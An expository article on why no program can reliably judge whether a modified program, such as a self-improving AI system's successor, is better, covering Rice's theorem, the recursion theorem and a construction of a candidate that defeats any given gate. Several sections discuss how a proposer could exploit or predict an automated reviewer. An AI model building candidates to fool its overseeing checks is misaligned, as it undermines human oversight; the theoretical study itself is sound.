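# The undecidability of verifying that a modified program is better

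## The decision to be made and the theorems behind the limit

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems programs can solve. Some of its oldest results concern programs that check other programs. No general method exists for determining from a program's text what it will do when it runs. This matters for software that rewrites its own code or builds its successor, because it needs a way to tell whether the new version is better, and "better" nearly always depends on what the new version will do. Anyone who relies on such a check needs to know exactly what is impossible, whether data from outside the system would change that, and how much the limit matters in practice.

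### One decision

The incumbent is the program now in use, here a program p that plans delivery rounds for a van. The candidate is q, a rewritten version of p that may replace it. The proposer is whatever produced q, which could be an engineer, a search procedure or p itself. Before q goes into service, a gate reads both programs and returns accept or reject. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a common pattern in current AI systems. In those systems, the update may be a code patch, a reworded prompt or new model weights, and the gate may be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model that scores outputs).

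Suppose that q plans shorter rounds than p on all 50 trial orders, but that before planning each round it runs a loop on the order's reference number n. The loop halves n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 and stops after 8 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. The loop has ended for every starting number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always ends (this is the Collatz problem). If it always ends, q serves every order better than p. If it fails to end for some n, q never returns a round for that order, while p does. A gate that must be right about q on every order therefore has to settle an open question in number theory, which 50 good trials cannot do.

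### Terms

A program here is a finite text in an ordinary programming language, run with no limit on memory or time. Any such text is a string of bits, so it can also be read as a whole number. This means p and q are names of programs and also numbers that other programs can take as input. φ_p(x) is the output of program p on input x. A program halts on x if it finishes and returns an output. It is total if it halts on every input and partial if it may run forever on some. We assume the old planner p is total, but nobody knows whether q is.

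A gate has to be total, since a gate that runs forever never delivers a verdict. Moser and colleagues write it as a function V(p, q) with the value 1 for accept and 0 for reject. They write J for the true score, the measure of performance that one actually cares about, which no program need be able to compute. Two definitions then fix what a good gate would be:

- V is sound if, for all p and q, V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p). A sound gate never accepts a candidate that is not an improvement.
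- V is complete if, for all p and q, J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1. A complete gate never rejects a candidate that is an improvement.

Suppose four of ten candidates are improvements. A gate that accepts only three of those four has made no soundness error, but it is incomplete because it rejected an improvement. A gate that accepts all four and two of the other candidates is unsound, although it missed no improvements. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but it is hard to achieve both.

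A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer. The lecture notes *Recursive and Recursively Enumerable Sets* (2009) give the equivalent definition for sets, calling a set decidable if its membership function, with values 0 and 1, is computable and total. A question is semi-decidable if some program halts whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. These terms are useful only for questions with infinitely many instances, because a question with finitely many is always decidable. Some program contains a list of the correct answers, even if nobody knows which program it is. The Collatz loop in q therefore illustrates difficulty but not undecidability, which requires a question about all programs.

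### The halting problem

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program a halts on a given input x. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof assumes that such a program exists and then builds a second program on which the first must be wrong.

Let H be the supposed program. For every pair (a, x) it halts, with output 1 if a halts on x and output 0 if a runs forever on x. Using H as a component, write a new program D. On input a, D computes H(a, a), which is H's verdict on program a running on its own number. If the verdict is 1, D enters an endless loop. If the verdict is 0, D stops at once. So D on input a always does the opposite of what a does on input a. A small invented table makes the pattern visible:

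| | input 0 | input 1 | input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| program 0 | halts | runs forever | halts |
| program 1 | halts | halts | halts |
| program 2 | runs forever | halts | runs forever |
| D | runs forever | runs forever | halts |

D's row is the diagonal of the table (program 0 on input 0, program 1 on input 1, and so on) with every entry reversed, which is why arguments of this kind are called diagonal arguments. But D is itself a program, so it has a number d and its own row in the table. If H(d, d) = 1, then D loops forever on input d. If H(d, d) = 0, then D halts on input d. H is wrong in both cases and has no other possible output, so H cannot exist.

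Halting is nonetheless semi-decidable, because one can run a on x and answer yes if it halts. The opposite question, whether a runs forever on x, is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could decide halting by alternating steps of the two procedures, since exactly one would eventually answer yes.

A time limit cannot reliably identify programs that never halt, because no program can calculate how long is enough to wait. Turing machines, a simple model of a computer that Turing introduced, show how fast the waiting times grow. One machine with five internal states and a two-symbol tape, starting from a blank tape, runs for 47,176,870 steps and then halts. A machine with six states halts only after more than 10^2879 steps. No computable formula in the number of states gives a safe limit for all machines, because such a formula would give a correct procedure for deciding whether any machine halts.

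### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that practically every other question about a program's behaviour is undecidable, just as halting is. He stated the result for the set of numbers that a program outputs. The version in common use today concerns the function that a program computes, and it needs two definitions.

A property of programs is behavioural (also called semantic or extensional) if it depends only on input and output. Whenever programs a and b compute the same function (φ_a = φ_b), either both have the property or neither does. "Returns a valid round for every order" is behavioural, but "is shorter than 400 lines" and "halts within five steps" are not, since two programs can compute the same function with different lengths and speeds. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least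 one lacks it.

**Rice's theorem.** No non-trivial behavioural property of programs is decidable.

The proof turns a decider for any such property into a decider for halting. Suppose that a total program R decides the property P. Let e be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that e lacks P. (If e has P, work with "does not have P" instead; deciding one decides the other.) Since P is non-trivial, some program b has it. Now take any program a and input x for which one wants to know whether a halts. Write a new program t that does the following on input n:

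1. run a on x, and throw the result away;
2. run b on n, and return the result.

If a halts on x, t always gets past its first step and computes exactly what b computes. Since b has P and P depends only on behaviour, t has P too. If a runs forever on x, t never reaches its second step, so it computes exactly what e computes and lacks P. Therefore R(t) = 1 if a halts on x, and R(t) = 0 if it does not. Constructing t only requires pasting text together, which always finishes, and t never has to be run. We could then decide the halting problem by constructing t and applying R to it. This is impossible, so R does not exist.

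Like t, the rewritten delivery planner consists of a computation that may or may not end, followed by a good planner. When the loop starts at 27, the computation ends after 111 steps and the planner runs. If there is a starting number from which the loop never reaches 1, the program will never produce a delivery round when started with that number.

Admitting only total programs makes some questions decidable, such as what a program returns on input 0, which we can learn by running it. It does not help with questions about everything the program will ever output. Let t(n) be 1 if program a has halted on x within n steps, and 0 otherwise. This t is total for every a, but it outputs 1 for some n exactly when a halts on x, so deciding whether t ever outputs 1 would decide whether a halts on x. Rice proved that even for total programs, no non-trivial property of the output set is decidable. He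 then extended this result to the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute when every loop has a limit fixed before the loop begins.

Some behavioural properties are still semi-decidable, and Rice's paper contains a quick test that rules out others. If a property of output sets holds of the empty set, it is not semi-decidable unless it holds of every program's output set. "Outputs the number 13 at some point" is semi-decidable, because a procedure can run the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps and report when 13 turns up. "Never outputs 13" is not semi-decidable, because it holds of a program that outputs nothing but not of every program. If outputting 13 is a fault, a search will eventually find it in any program that has it, but no procedure halts with a yes for exactly the programs that are free of it.

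### From Rice's theorem to self-improving programs

Rice wrote about sets of numbers, and work on programs that improve themselves came much later. Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, modelled thinking systems, natural or artificial, as machines that evolve over time while interacting with their surroundings. He placed them in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable questions by how "there is" and "for every" alternate in their statement. Halting is on the first level because it means that there is a number of steps after which a program stops. A program fails to be total if there is an input such that, for every number of steps, the program is still running, which has the form of the second level, Σ₂. Wiedermann argued that Σ₂ is an upper bound on human-level intelligence, and that even exponential growth in computing power would not take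 machines past it, because the level contains problems whose complexity outgrows every computable function. His argument concerns which problems a later machine could solve, not whether a gate could recognise that machine as better than its predecessor.

Yampolskiy (2015) introduced Rice's theorem to this question in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. He considered systems that search the space of possible program texts for a better version of themselves and must test the programs they find. He took Rice's theorem to mean that one cannot test an arbitrarily chosen program for a non-trivial property such as being very intelligent. His wording is looser than the theorem, which covers only behavioural properties and rules out a single method that works for all programs, but does not rule out an answer for a particular program. His application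 of the theorem is sound as long as the property is behavioural. Two works from 2026 make it precise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives from Rice's theorem that no total procedure decides whether an arbitrary successor program is an improvement, and Moser and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gates by constructing, for any given gate, a candidate that defeats it.

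Yampolskiy wrote that the theorem is about arbitrarily chosen programs, and that programs people have designed "with a specific goal in mind" avoid the problem. Later retellings of his argument need to keep this qualification. Rice had made much the same reservation in 1953, remarking that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions". It came up again after Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that computability theory shows nobody could contain a superintelligent machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, pointed out that a program which prints one harmless sentence and stops is perfectly predictable, and that engineers have formally verified something as large as an operating system. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disagreed with Alfonseca and colleagues,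 and concluded that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a given trait is decidable for arbitrary machines.

The qualification is right, but Yampolskiy's phrasing makes the exemption sound easier to obtain than it is. If the proposer can submit any program in a general-purpose language, it can submit the two-step program t from the proof, and the theorem applies in full whatever the proposer intends. The exemption has to come from some fact about the candidates that the gate can use. Even then, as Yampolskiy went on to say, if one well-designed program is stronger at chess and another at poker, somebody still has to decide which is the improvement.

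## Saying what counts as better

The difficulty of checking whether a modified program is better depends on what "better" means. Under some definitions, the gate only has to run the candidate until a good result appears, while under others, no run is long enough to decide the question. The arithmetical hierarchy, which Wiedermann used to rank thinking systems, sorts definitions by this difference.

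### Claims that running can confirm or refute

Any gate can check whether program q, started on input n, returns the output y within s steps, because it only has to run q for that many steps. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies harder claims, which put "there is" and "for every" in front of checkable questions like this one.

"q halts on input 27" is a Σ₁ claim, because it means that there is a number of steps after which q has halted. Σ₁ claims are the semi-decidable ones, which a long enough run confirms if they are true. "q runs forever on input 27" is a Π₁ claim, because it means that for every number of steps, q is still running. A run can refute a Π₁ claim but never confirm it. Second-level claims alternate between "there is" and "for every", with Σ₂ claims starting with "there is" and Π₂ claims with "for every". "q halts on every input" is Π₂, because it means that for every input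 there is a number of steps after which q has halted. Its negation, "q is not total", is Σ₂. Two phrases of the same kind in a row count as one, because a program can work through all pairs of, for example, an input and a number of steps in a single list.

The levels, like decidability, apply to questions about all programs at once, so a short proof may still settle a Π₂ claim about one particular q.

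### Four definitions in order

**(a) One known failure.** Suppose the old delivery planner p returns an invalid round for order 27, and q counts as better if it returns a valid one. The gate runs q on order 27, where we know the loop ends, and checks the round. This criterion is Σ₁, so a gate can confirm every improvement of this kind, but it may run forever on a candidate that never halts.

**(b) The same test with an unknown incumbent.** Moser and colleagues give a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. So q improves on p only if q scores 1 and p scores 0. Running q can confirm that it scores 1. But p scores 0 if, for every number of steps, it has not yet returned 1, and that is a Π₁ claim. For example, if q is a one-line program that returns 1, it improves on p exactly when p never returns 1, which running p cannot always confirm. Running the programs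 cannot always refute an improvement either. If p returns 0 at once, the claim that q improves on p is false exactly when q never returns 1.

Running the programs can give only a provisional verdict. The gate starts with "no", switches to "yes" when q succeeds, and switches back if p succeeds too. If q succeeds after 40 steps and p after 9,000, the verdict is wrong for the 8,960 steps in between. The verdict changes at most twice, but an observer cannot tell whether it will change again. This problem disappears if we know that p is total, because we can then run p to the end and return to case (a).

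A fixed pass mark also removes p from the question. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* uses one in its theorem, which concerns programs whose expected performance reaches a threshold θ. But passing is not the same as improving. If θ is 0.8 and the incumbent scores 0.9, a successor that scores 0.85 passes even though it is worse than the incumbent.

**(c) No forbidden output.** Suppose p sometimes sends the van down a road closed to vans, and q counts as better if it never does so for any order. This condition is Π₁, like "never outputs 13", so testing can refute it with one bad round but can't confirm it with any number of clean ones. A program that never returns a round also satisfies the definition, so a buyer of planners would probably want a stronger one.

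**(d) Right on every input.** Suppose p does not return a valid round for every order, and q counts as better if it does. For every order there must be a number of steps after which q has returned a valid round, so the claim is Π₂. A wrong round would refute the claim, but if q loops forever on some order, no amount of waiting reveals that the loop is endless. If we already know that q is total, only a wrong round can refute the claim, so it drops to Π₁.

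| q is better if | Level | What running can do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) it is right on one input where we know p fails | Σ₁ | confirm |
| (b) it is right on one input and p, about which we know nothing, is not | a Σ₁ claim joined to a Π₁ claim | neither confirm nor refute in general |
| (c) it never produces a forbidden output | Π₁ | refute |
| (d) it is right on every input | Π₂ | neither confirm nor refute in general |

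### Running time

Many useful modifications change only how fast a program runs. Insertion sort and merge sort both sort a list, but insertion sort takes on the order of n² steps and merge sort n log n. For a list of 1,000 items, that is roughly 1,000,000 steps versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The two programs compute the same function, so no behavioural property can distinguish them, and Rice's theorem therefore does not apply directly to speed.

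Some definitions of improvement take speed into account. In Mahoney's definition, which Yampolskiy reports, the value of a program at time t depends on its output after t steps, and a program that has not finished by then counts as having output 0. A slower program can therefore score lower than a faster one that computes the same function.

Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, closed part of the gap by proving a version of Rice's theorem for sets of programs that he called complexity cliques. If a clique contains a program, it also contains every other program that computes the same function with the same growth in running time. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021), in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, extended the approach and used the two sorting methods as an example. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts correctly in time that grows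 like n log n. Nor can any program decide whether an arbitrary program's running time grows at most that fast, whatever it computes, and the same holds for other growth rates.

Their theorem also limits gates that are allowed to miss some programs that qualify. A total checker that never wrongly certifies a program as taking at least cubic time must fail to certify some programs that take exponential time. Baldan and colleagues prove a related result for automatic optimisers. Any total program that rewrites programs leaves the growth rate of at least one of them unchanged, even if it can change what they compute. These results require a model of computation in which one program can simulate all others without changing their growth rates. Single-tape Turing machines have such a program, but machines with several tapes seem not to.

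Growth rates ignore constant factors, so an engineer may prefer an explicit limit, such as at most T(n) steps on every input of length n. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) settled when a program can check such a limit. For machines with several tapes, the question is undecidable exactly when T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n. To see why, take any machine H and build a new machine that, on an input of length n, simulates n + 1 steps of H on a blank tape and then stops, taking exactly n + 1 steps, but loops forever if H halts in fewer than n + 1 steps. The new machine stays within the limit on all inputs if and only if H never halts. If H halts after 40 steps, for example, the new machine stays within the limit on every input up to length 39 and never finishes on a longer one.

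A time limit T(n) that is below n + 1 at some length n is easy to check, because a machine that meets it cannot read all of a long input. With T(n) = 5, a machine that stops within five steps on every input of length 5 never reads a sixth symbol of any input, so testing every input up to length 5 is enough.

Single-tape machines are an exception. Gajser found that a program can check whether such a machine keeps to any reasonable time limit that grows more slowly than n log n, such as 100n + 1. But single-tape machines that fast can only recognise patterns that need a fixed amount of memory, so they cannot, for instance, test whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match. The checking may also be slow. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (2013) describes how a machine that is allowed to guess can detect violations of the limit 100n +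 1. If the machine being checked has k states, this takes on the order of k^102 steps, or 10^102 for ten states.

The claim that a program always finishes within a computable limit T(n) is Π₁, because one late answer refutes it. "Runs in polynomial time" is harder. It is Σ₂, because it says that some polynomial bounds the running time on every input. A deadline can make correctness easier to judge. "Returns a valid round for every order" is Π₂, but adding "within T(n) steps" makes it Π₁, because the gate can reject q once the deadline passes without an answer.

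### Trade-offs between tasks

Yampolskiy's programs for chess and poker raise a difficulty unrelated to halting. He calls it the "multidimensionality of optimization" and holds that every change gains in some areas and loses in others. His point holds for general-purpose software, but it is too strong as a claim about every change, since a rewrite that returns the same answers sooner and uses no more memory loses nothing. He himself treats such efficiency gains as measurable when a program has a single task.

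Suppose that p scores 60 at chess and 40 at poker, that q scores 50 and 70, and that a third program r scores 65 and 45. Under one cautious rule, a program is better than another if it is at least as good at every task and strictly better at one. Then r is better than p, but neither p nor q is better than the other. This ordering is partial, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. A sound gate must reject a change from p to q and also a change from q to p, so whichever of the two came first stays in service.

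A weighted average ranks every pair of programs. Let chess have weight w and poker weight 1 − w. Then p scores 40 + 20w and q scores 70 − 20w, so p is ahead when w is above 0.75 and q is ahead when it is below. At w = 0.5 the scores are 50 and 60, and at w = 0.9 they are 58 and 52. The ranking of the same two programs therefore depends on w, which somebody has to supply because the programs' code does not contain it.

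A definition of "better" must also specify how to weight rewards over time. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare an agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The totals are equal at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. A gate would therefore reject the explorer as a replacement if it compared the totals at round 100, but accept it at round 1,000.

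If the list of tasks never ends, comparing two programs is hard even with fixed weights. Suppose the tasks have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a program earns a task's weight by solving it. After a long run, q has solved tasks 1 and 3, for a total of 0.625, and p has solved only task 1, for 0.5. If p later solves task 2, it moves ahead with 0.75. For q to be better, there must be some number that q's total eventually exceeds and p's total never exceeds, which is a Σ₂ claim.

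### General intelligence as a score

Requiring improvement in every computable environment does not avoid the need to choose tasks. An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, among agents that always choose some action, none is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two such agents ever act differently, there is a first situation in which they do. One environment leads both agents to that situation, then gives reward 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 forever for any other. The first agent does better there, and the second does better in an environment with the rewards swapped. Under this requirement, a gate that rejects every candidate would be both sound and complete, because there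 would be no improvements to miss. Moser and colleagues exclude this case from their general impossibility result by requiring two attainable scores, one higher than the other.

Some weighting of environments is therefore necessary, and Legg and Hutter proposed one that covers all of them. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1.

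V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with K(μ) = 10 has weight 1/1,024 and one with K(μ) = 20 has weight 1/1,048,576. Raising the expected reward by 0.001 in the simpler environment adds slightly more to the score than raising it from 0 to 1 in the more complex one.

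Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, below a simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. A gate using this measure would therefore count replacing Deep Blue with that agent as progress. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they set out to measure generality. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the weighting because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest determine nearly the whole score. It proposes ways of comparing agents directly, but concedes that they are even harder to compute.

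No program computes K, so no program computes Υ, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition of intelligence, not a test. A gate would have to use an approximation. Dependence on the reference machine is, if anything, a more serious problem for a gate, because it affects which verdict is correct. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits, which matters little when K measures the length of a description, but in Υ a ten-bit change in K multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

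Leike and Hutter showed how extreme this can be. Suppose p and q begin with different actions. Suppose also that weight 0.999 goes to an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after p's first action and 0 forever after q's, and that the remaining 0.001 is spread over all environments in the usual way. Every environment still has some weight, as the definition requires, but p scores above 0.999 and q below 0.001. Swapping the rewards reverses the ranking. With similar constructions, they gave an agent that does nothing a score close to the highest possible, and gave AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises Υ for its own reference machine, a score close to the lowest on another reference machine.

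Such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for a natural one. If we require the machine to have a short translation into some other machine, we then have to choose that other machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this problem with prediction, where changing the machine changes the number of errors on a computable sequence only by a constant. There can be no such guarantee for AIXI. Choosing the reference machine sets the weights for every environment at once, much as choosing w set the balance between chess and poker.

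## Why no program can judge every modification correctly

Running two programs cannot always show which is better, and neither can analysing their texts or any other method a program can follow. Moser and colleagues prove this even for their simple score, in which J(p) = 1 if p halts on input 0 with output 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete for this score. For any gate, the proof constructs a candidate that is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it.

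### Programs that use their own text

This candidate has to compute the gate's verdict on itself, so it needs its own text to give to the gate. It cannot simply contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would be as long as the whole program. Quines, which are programs that print their own text, get round this by storing a template and using it twice. The following line of Python is a quine:

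`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The string c is a template for the whole line, with %r marking where the string itself belongs. The print instruction replaces %r with c and turns the double percent sign into a single one, which produces exactly the line above. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938.

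**Kleene's recursion theorem.** Let f be any total program that turns program texts into program texts. Then there is a program e that computes the same function as f(e).

To find e, first define s(x), for any program x, as the text of a program that does the following on input n:

1. run x on its own text, and treat the result as a program;
2. run that program on n.

Writing s(x) only requires pasting x into a fixed text, so it always finishes. Let m be a program that returns f(s(x)) on input x, and let e be s(m). On input n, e first runs m on m, which returns f(s(m)). This is f(e), since e is s(m). Then e runs f(e) on n. So on every input, e and f(e) either give the same output or both run forever.

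The theorem may seem surprising because, as the Alignment Forum's explanatory page *Rice's theorem* notes, one would expect some change to a program's code to alter what it does in every case. But even adding 1 to the output makes no difference to a program that never returns an output.

The theorem lets a programmer write a program that uses its own text as ordinary data. If f(e) is a program that prints e, the theorem gives a quine, which is a program that prints its own text. If f(e) is a program that runs a gate on e, the theorem gives a program that runs the gate on its own text.

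### The candidate that defeats the gate

Let V be any gate, and let p be the one-line program that returns 0 on every input. Then J(p) = 0, and a candidate improves on p exactly when it returns 1 on input 0. For any program text e, let f(e) be a program that does the following on input 0:

1. run the gate to compute V(p, e);
2. return 0 if the gate accepts, and return 1 if it rejects.

Computing f(e) only requires inserting e into a fixed text, so f is total whatever V does. By the recursion theorem, some program q behaves exactly like the program f(q). On input 0, q therefore computes the gate's verdict on q and then behaves so that the verdict is wrong.

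| Verdict on q | Output of q on input 0 | J(q) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 0 | 0 | V accepts a candidate that is no better than p, so it is not sound |
| reject | 1 | 1 | V rejects an improvement, so it is not complete |

Two crude gates illustrate the two rows. The first accepts any candidate whose text contains the instruction "return 1". The text of q contains this instruction, for use after a rejection, so the gate accepts q, and q returns 0. The second gate runs the candidate for 1,000 steps and accepts it if it has returned 1 by then. But q begins by running this very gate, which takes more than 1,000 steps, so q has returned nothing when the time is up. The gate rejects q, and q then returns 1. Raising the limit to a million steps only makes q slower. (If the score itself ignored everything after the limit, the rejection would be correct, which is why Moser and colleagues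 can recover a correct gate for scores with a time limit.)

The proof needs V to be total only so that q gets past its first step. A procedure that sometimes runs forever can avoid the contradiction. One such procedure runs the candidate on input 0 and accepts it if it returns 1. This procedure never halts on the q built for it, because q runs the procedure, which runs q, and so on without end.

### What the proof needs from the score

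Moser and colleagues point out that the same proof works for any score J that depends only on a program's behaviour (extensionality) and for which there are two computable functions, ψ_lo and ψ_hi, with J(ψ_lo) < J(ψ_hi) (attainable comparability). Let p compute ψ_lo, and let q run the gate on its own code, then behave like ψ_lo if the gate accepts and like ψ_hi if it rejects. In the delivery example, p might plan valid but long rounds, and q would plan as badly as p if accepted and as well as the best available planner if rejected.

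Because J is extensional, running the gate first does not affect q's score. If J depended on speed, q might score lower than the good planner it imitates, and the argument would fail.

The second property requires more than a difference in scores. Suppose the only attainable results were 60 at chess and 40 at poker, or 50 at chess and 70 at poker. The cautious rule ranks neither result above the other, so a gate that rejects every modification would be right about every pair.

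Many practical measures have both properties. Examples are the success rate on a benchmark and the expected reward in an environment with random events, provided that neither depends on running time. These measures involve many inputs or a long interaction, while the score in Theorem 1 involves a single run, but this difference does not matter.

### Searching for one improvement

A proposer often supplies many candidates, and a single good one is enough for progress. This raises the question of whether a program could find an improvement without being able to judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues define a searcher S as a total program that receives the incumbent p and the text e of a proposer. The proposer generates an endless list of candidates, and S either returns one of them or reports that it found no improvement. S is sound if everything it returns is an improvement, and weakly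 complete if it returns something whenever the list contains an improvement. If four of the first ten candidates are improvements, S may return any of the four.

Their Theorem 2 states that no searcher is sound and weakly complete for all proposers, even though S can read the proposer's code. Let p again be the program that returns 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a proposer e whose list starts with a program q and continues with endless copies of p, where q uses the text of e. On input 0, q computes S(p, e), returns 0 if the result is q, and returns 1 otherwise. S has three possible results:

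- **S returns q.** Then q returns 0 and is no better than p, so S is not sound.
- **S returns p.** No program is better than itself, so S is not sound.
- **S reports that it found nothing.** Then q returns 1 and is an improvement, so S is not weakly complete.

The list contains only two different programs, so the difficulty does not come from the number of candidates. The requirement to choose from the list does matter, because we know that this p scores 0, and a searcher that could return any program could always return the one-line program that outputs 1.

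The construction from the proof of Rice's theorem gives a shorter proof. The proposer repeatedly offers a single program t, which runs a program a on an input x and then returns 1. S must return t if a halts on x and report that it found nothing otherwise, so S would decide the halting problem. Searching is no easier than judging when the proposer offers only one program, because the two tasks are then the same. The proposer also doesn't need to refer to S to make it fail.

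### Coins, secrecy, memory and several agents

Real gates often differ from V. A gate that flips coins, for example, gives q no fixed verdict to contradict, but Proposition 1 of Moser and colleagues shows that it still cannot judge every modification reliably. Suppose a gate halts whatever the coins show, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts every other candidate with probability at most 1/3. An ordinary program can run this gate on every possible sequence of flips and count the acceptances. If the gate flips three coins and accepts after six of the eight possible sequences, its probability of accepting is 0.75.

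The count always finishes because, by König's lemma, a tree with two branches at each flip is finite if every path through it ends. A new gate that accepts whenever the probability is at least 1/2 would be sound and complete, which contradicts Theorem 1. Moser and colleagues cite a 1956 result that extends this conclusion to gates that halt with probability one.

The error limits in Proposition 1 apply to each pair of programs separately. A gate that correctly judges two thirds of the candidates it usually receives can fail to meet these limits, so the proposition does not rule out such a gate.

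Another possible defence is to keep the gate's code secret, because the candidate q contains that code and a proposer who cannot see it cannot write q. Moser and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns which pairs of programs exist, whether or not anyone can find them. They regard secrecy as a defence against a specific attacker that does not repair the guarantee. In an appendix, however, they write that the self-referential construction fails if the proposer has no information about the gate. These statements are compatible, because q can exist even if a particular proposer never submits it.

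Keeping the proposer ignorant of the gate is not enough to make correct judgement possible, though the appendix could suggest that it is. A proposer that submits the program t for every a and x uses no information about the gate, yet a gate that judged all these candidates correctly would decide the halting problem. Banning candidates that contain a copy of the gate fails for the same reason. A gate can judge everything a proposer submits correctly only if those submissions are restricted in some helpful way.

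A gate may also store earlier candidates and verdicts in a memory. Moser and colleagues treat this memory as an extra input s, so the gate computes V(p, q, s). For any fixed s this is an ordinary gate, so by Theorem 1 it fails on some candidate, though which one may depend on s.

The last extension covers pipelines in which one agent proposes changes, another reviews them, and an orchestrator passes messages and applies updates. A single program can simulate all the agents and their messages. If only the proposing agent changes, the pipeline's score depends only on that agent's program. Suppose a bad program makes the pipeline score 0 and a good one makes it score 1. Then there is a replacement program that computes the gate's verdict on itself, and behaves like the bad program if the gate accepts it and like the good one if the gate rejects it.

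The proposing agent may not have the gate's code, but it can ask the reviewer, study past verdicts or read the reviewer's comments, and so may learn to predict verdicts. A candidate that acts on a wrong prediction does not defeat the gate. All these results concern gates that are programs, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

### What the result adds to Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof techniques are classical and that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. For a fixed p, "q improves on p" is a non-trivial property of q's behaviour, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

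Moser and colleagues claim three additions. They construct a specific candidate on which a given gate fails, extend the result from judging to searching, and identify limits on time and the number of candidates that restore the guarantees. They also provide versions of the three corresponding theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The first addition is smaller than it sounds, because the usual proof of Rice's theorem also yields such a candidate. Let R be any total program meant to decide whether a program returns 1 on input 0. Let D be a program that, on input a, writes the program "run a on a, then return 1" and applies R to it. D loops forever if R answers yes and halts if R answers no. Let t be the program "run D on D, then return 1". If R answers yes for t, D loops and t never returns. If R answers no, D halts and t returns 1. So t, like q, succeeds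 exactly when R rejects it. The only difference is that q returns a wrong answer if R accepts it, while t runs forever.

Moser and colleagues also say they have proved the folklore claim that a proposer which can model the gate will unavoidably be able to exploit it. But exploiting a gate requires a wrong acceptance, and Theorem 1 guarantees only that the gate will either wrongly accept or wrongly reject some modification. The gate with the 1,000-step limit fails on q by rejecting an improvement, which doesn't help a dishonest proposer. A gate that rejects everything can't be exploited at all. The theorem does show that a gate which can't be exploited must reject some improvements.

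### All candidates and one candidate

By Theorem 1, every gate misjudges some pair of programs, but there is no pair that every gate misjudges. For any p and q, the gate that accepts everything is right if q is an improvement on p, and the gate that rejects everything is right if it is not. One of these two gates is therefore right even about the delivery planner with the Collatz loop, although nobody knows which.

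Even q, the candidate that V misjudges, is easy to judge correctly by running V on p and q and reversing its verdict. A second gate W could do this for q and agree with V about everything else, so it would make one fewer error. But W is also a gate, so the same construction produces another candidate on which W fails.

Every gate makes infinitely many errors, so correcting them one by one never ends. If a gate made only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not determine how often these errors occur, so they may still be rare among the candidates that a particular proposer submits.

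A sound gate can still allow progress. For example, a gate that accepts only the change from the program that returns 0 to the program that returns 1 is sound, and that change is a real improvement. Better sound gates accept many more improvements, but each must also miss infinitely many. If a gate missed only finitely many, adding a table of them would make it complete, which is impossible. A program can also improve without a gate, through a lucky, unchecked change.

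Moser and colleagues write that their theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur". In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) calls self-improvement schemes ill-posed if they rely on a system certifying its own general intelligence, but his theorem rules out only certifiers that are right about every system.

### How far the theorem reaches

Short summaries of Rice's theorem tend to omit the word "every". *Rice's theorem*, a set of course notes from the University of Bristol, introduces the theorem by saying that telling what a program does from its source code is "either trivial or impossible". This is true of a single method that must work for every program, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about each individual program.

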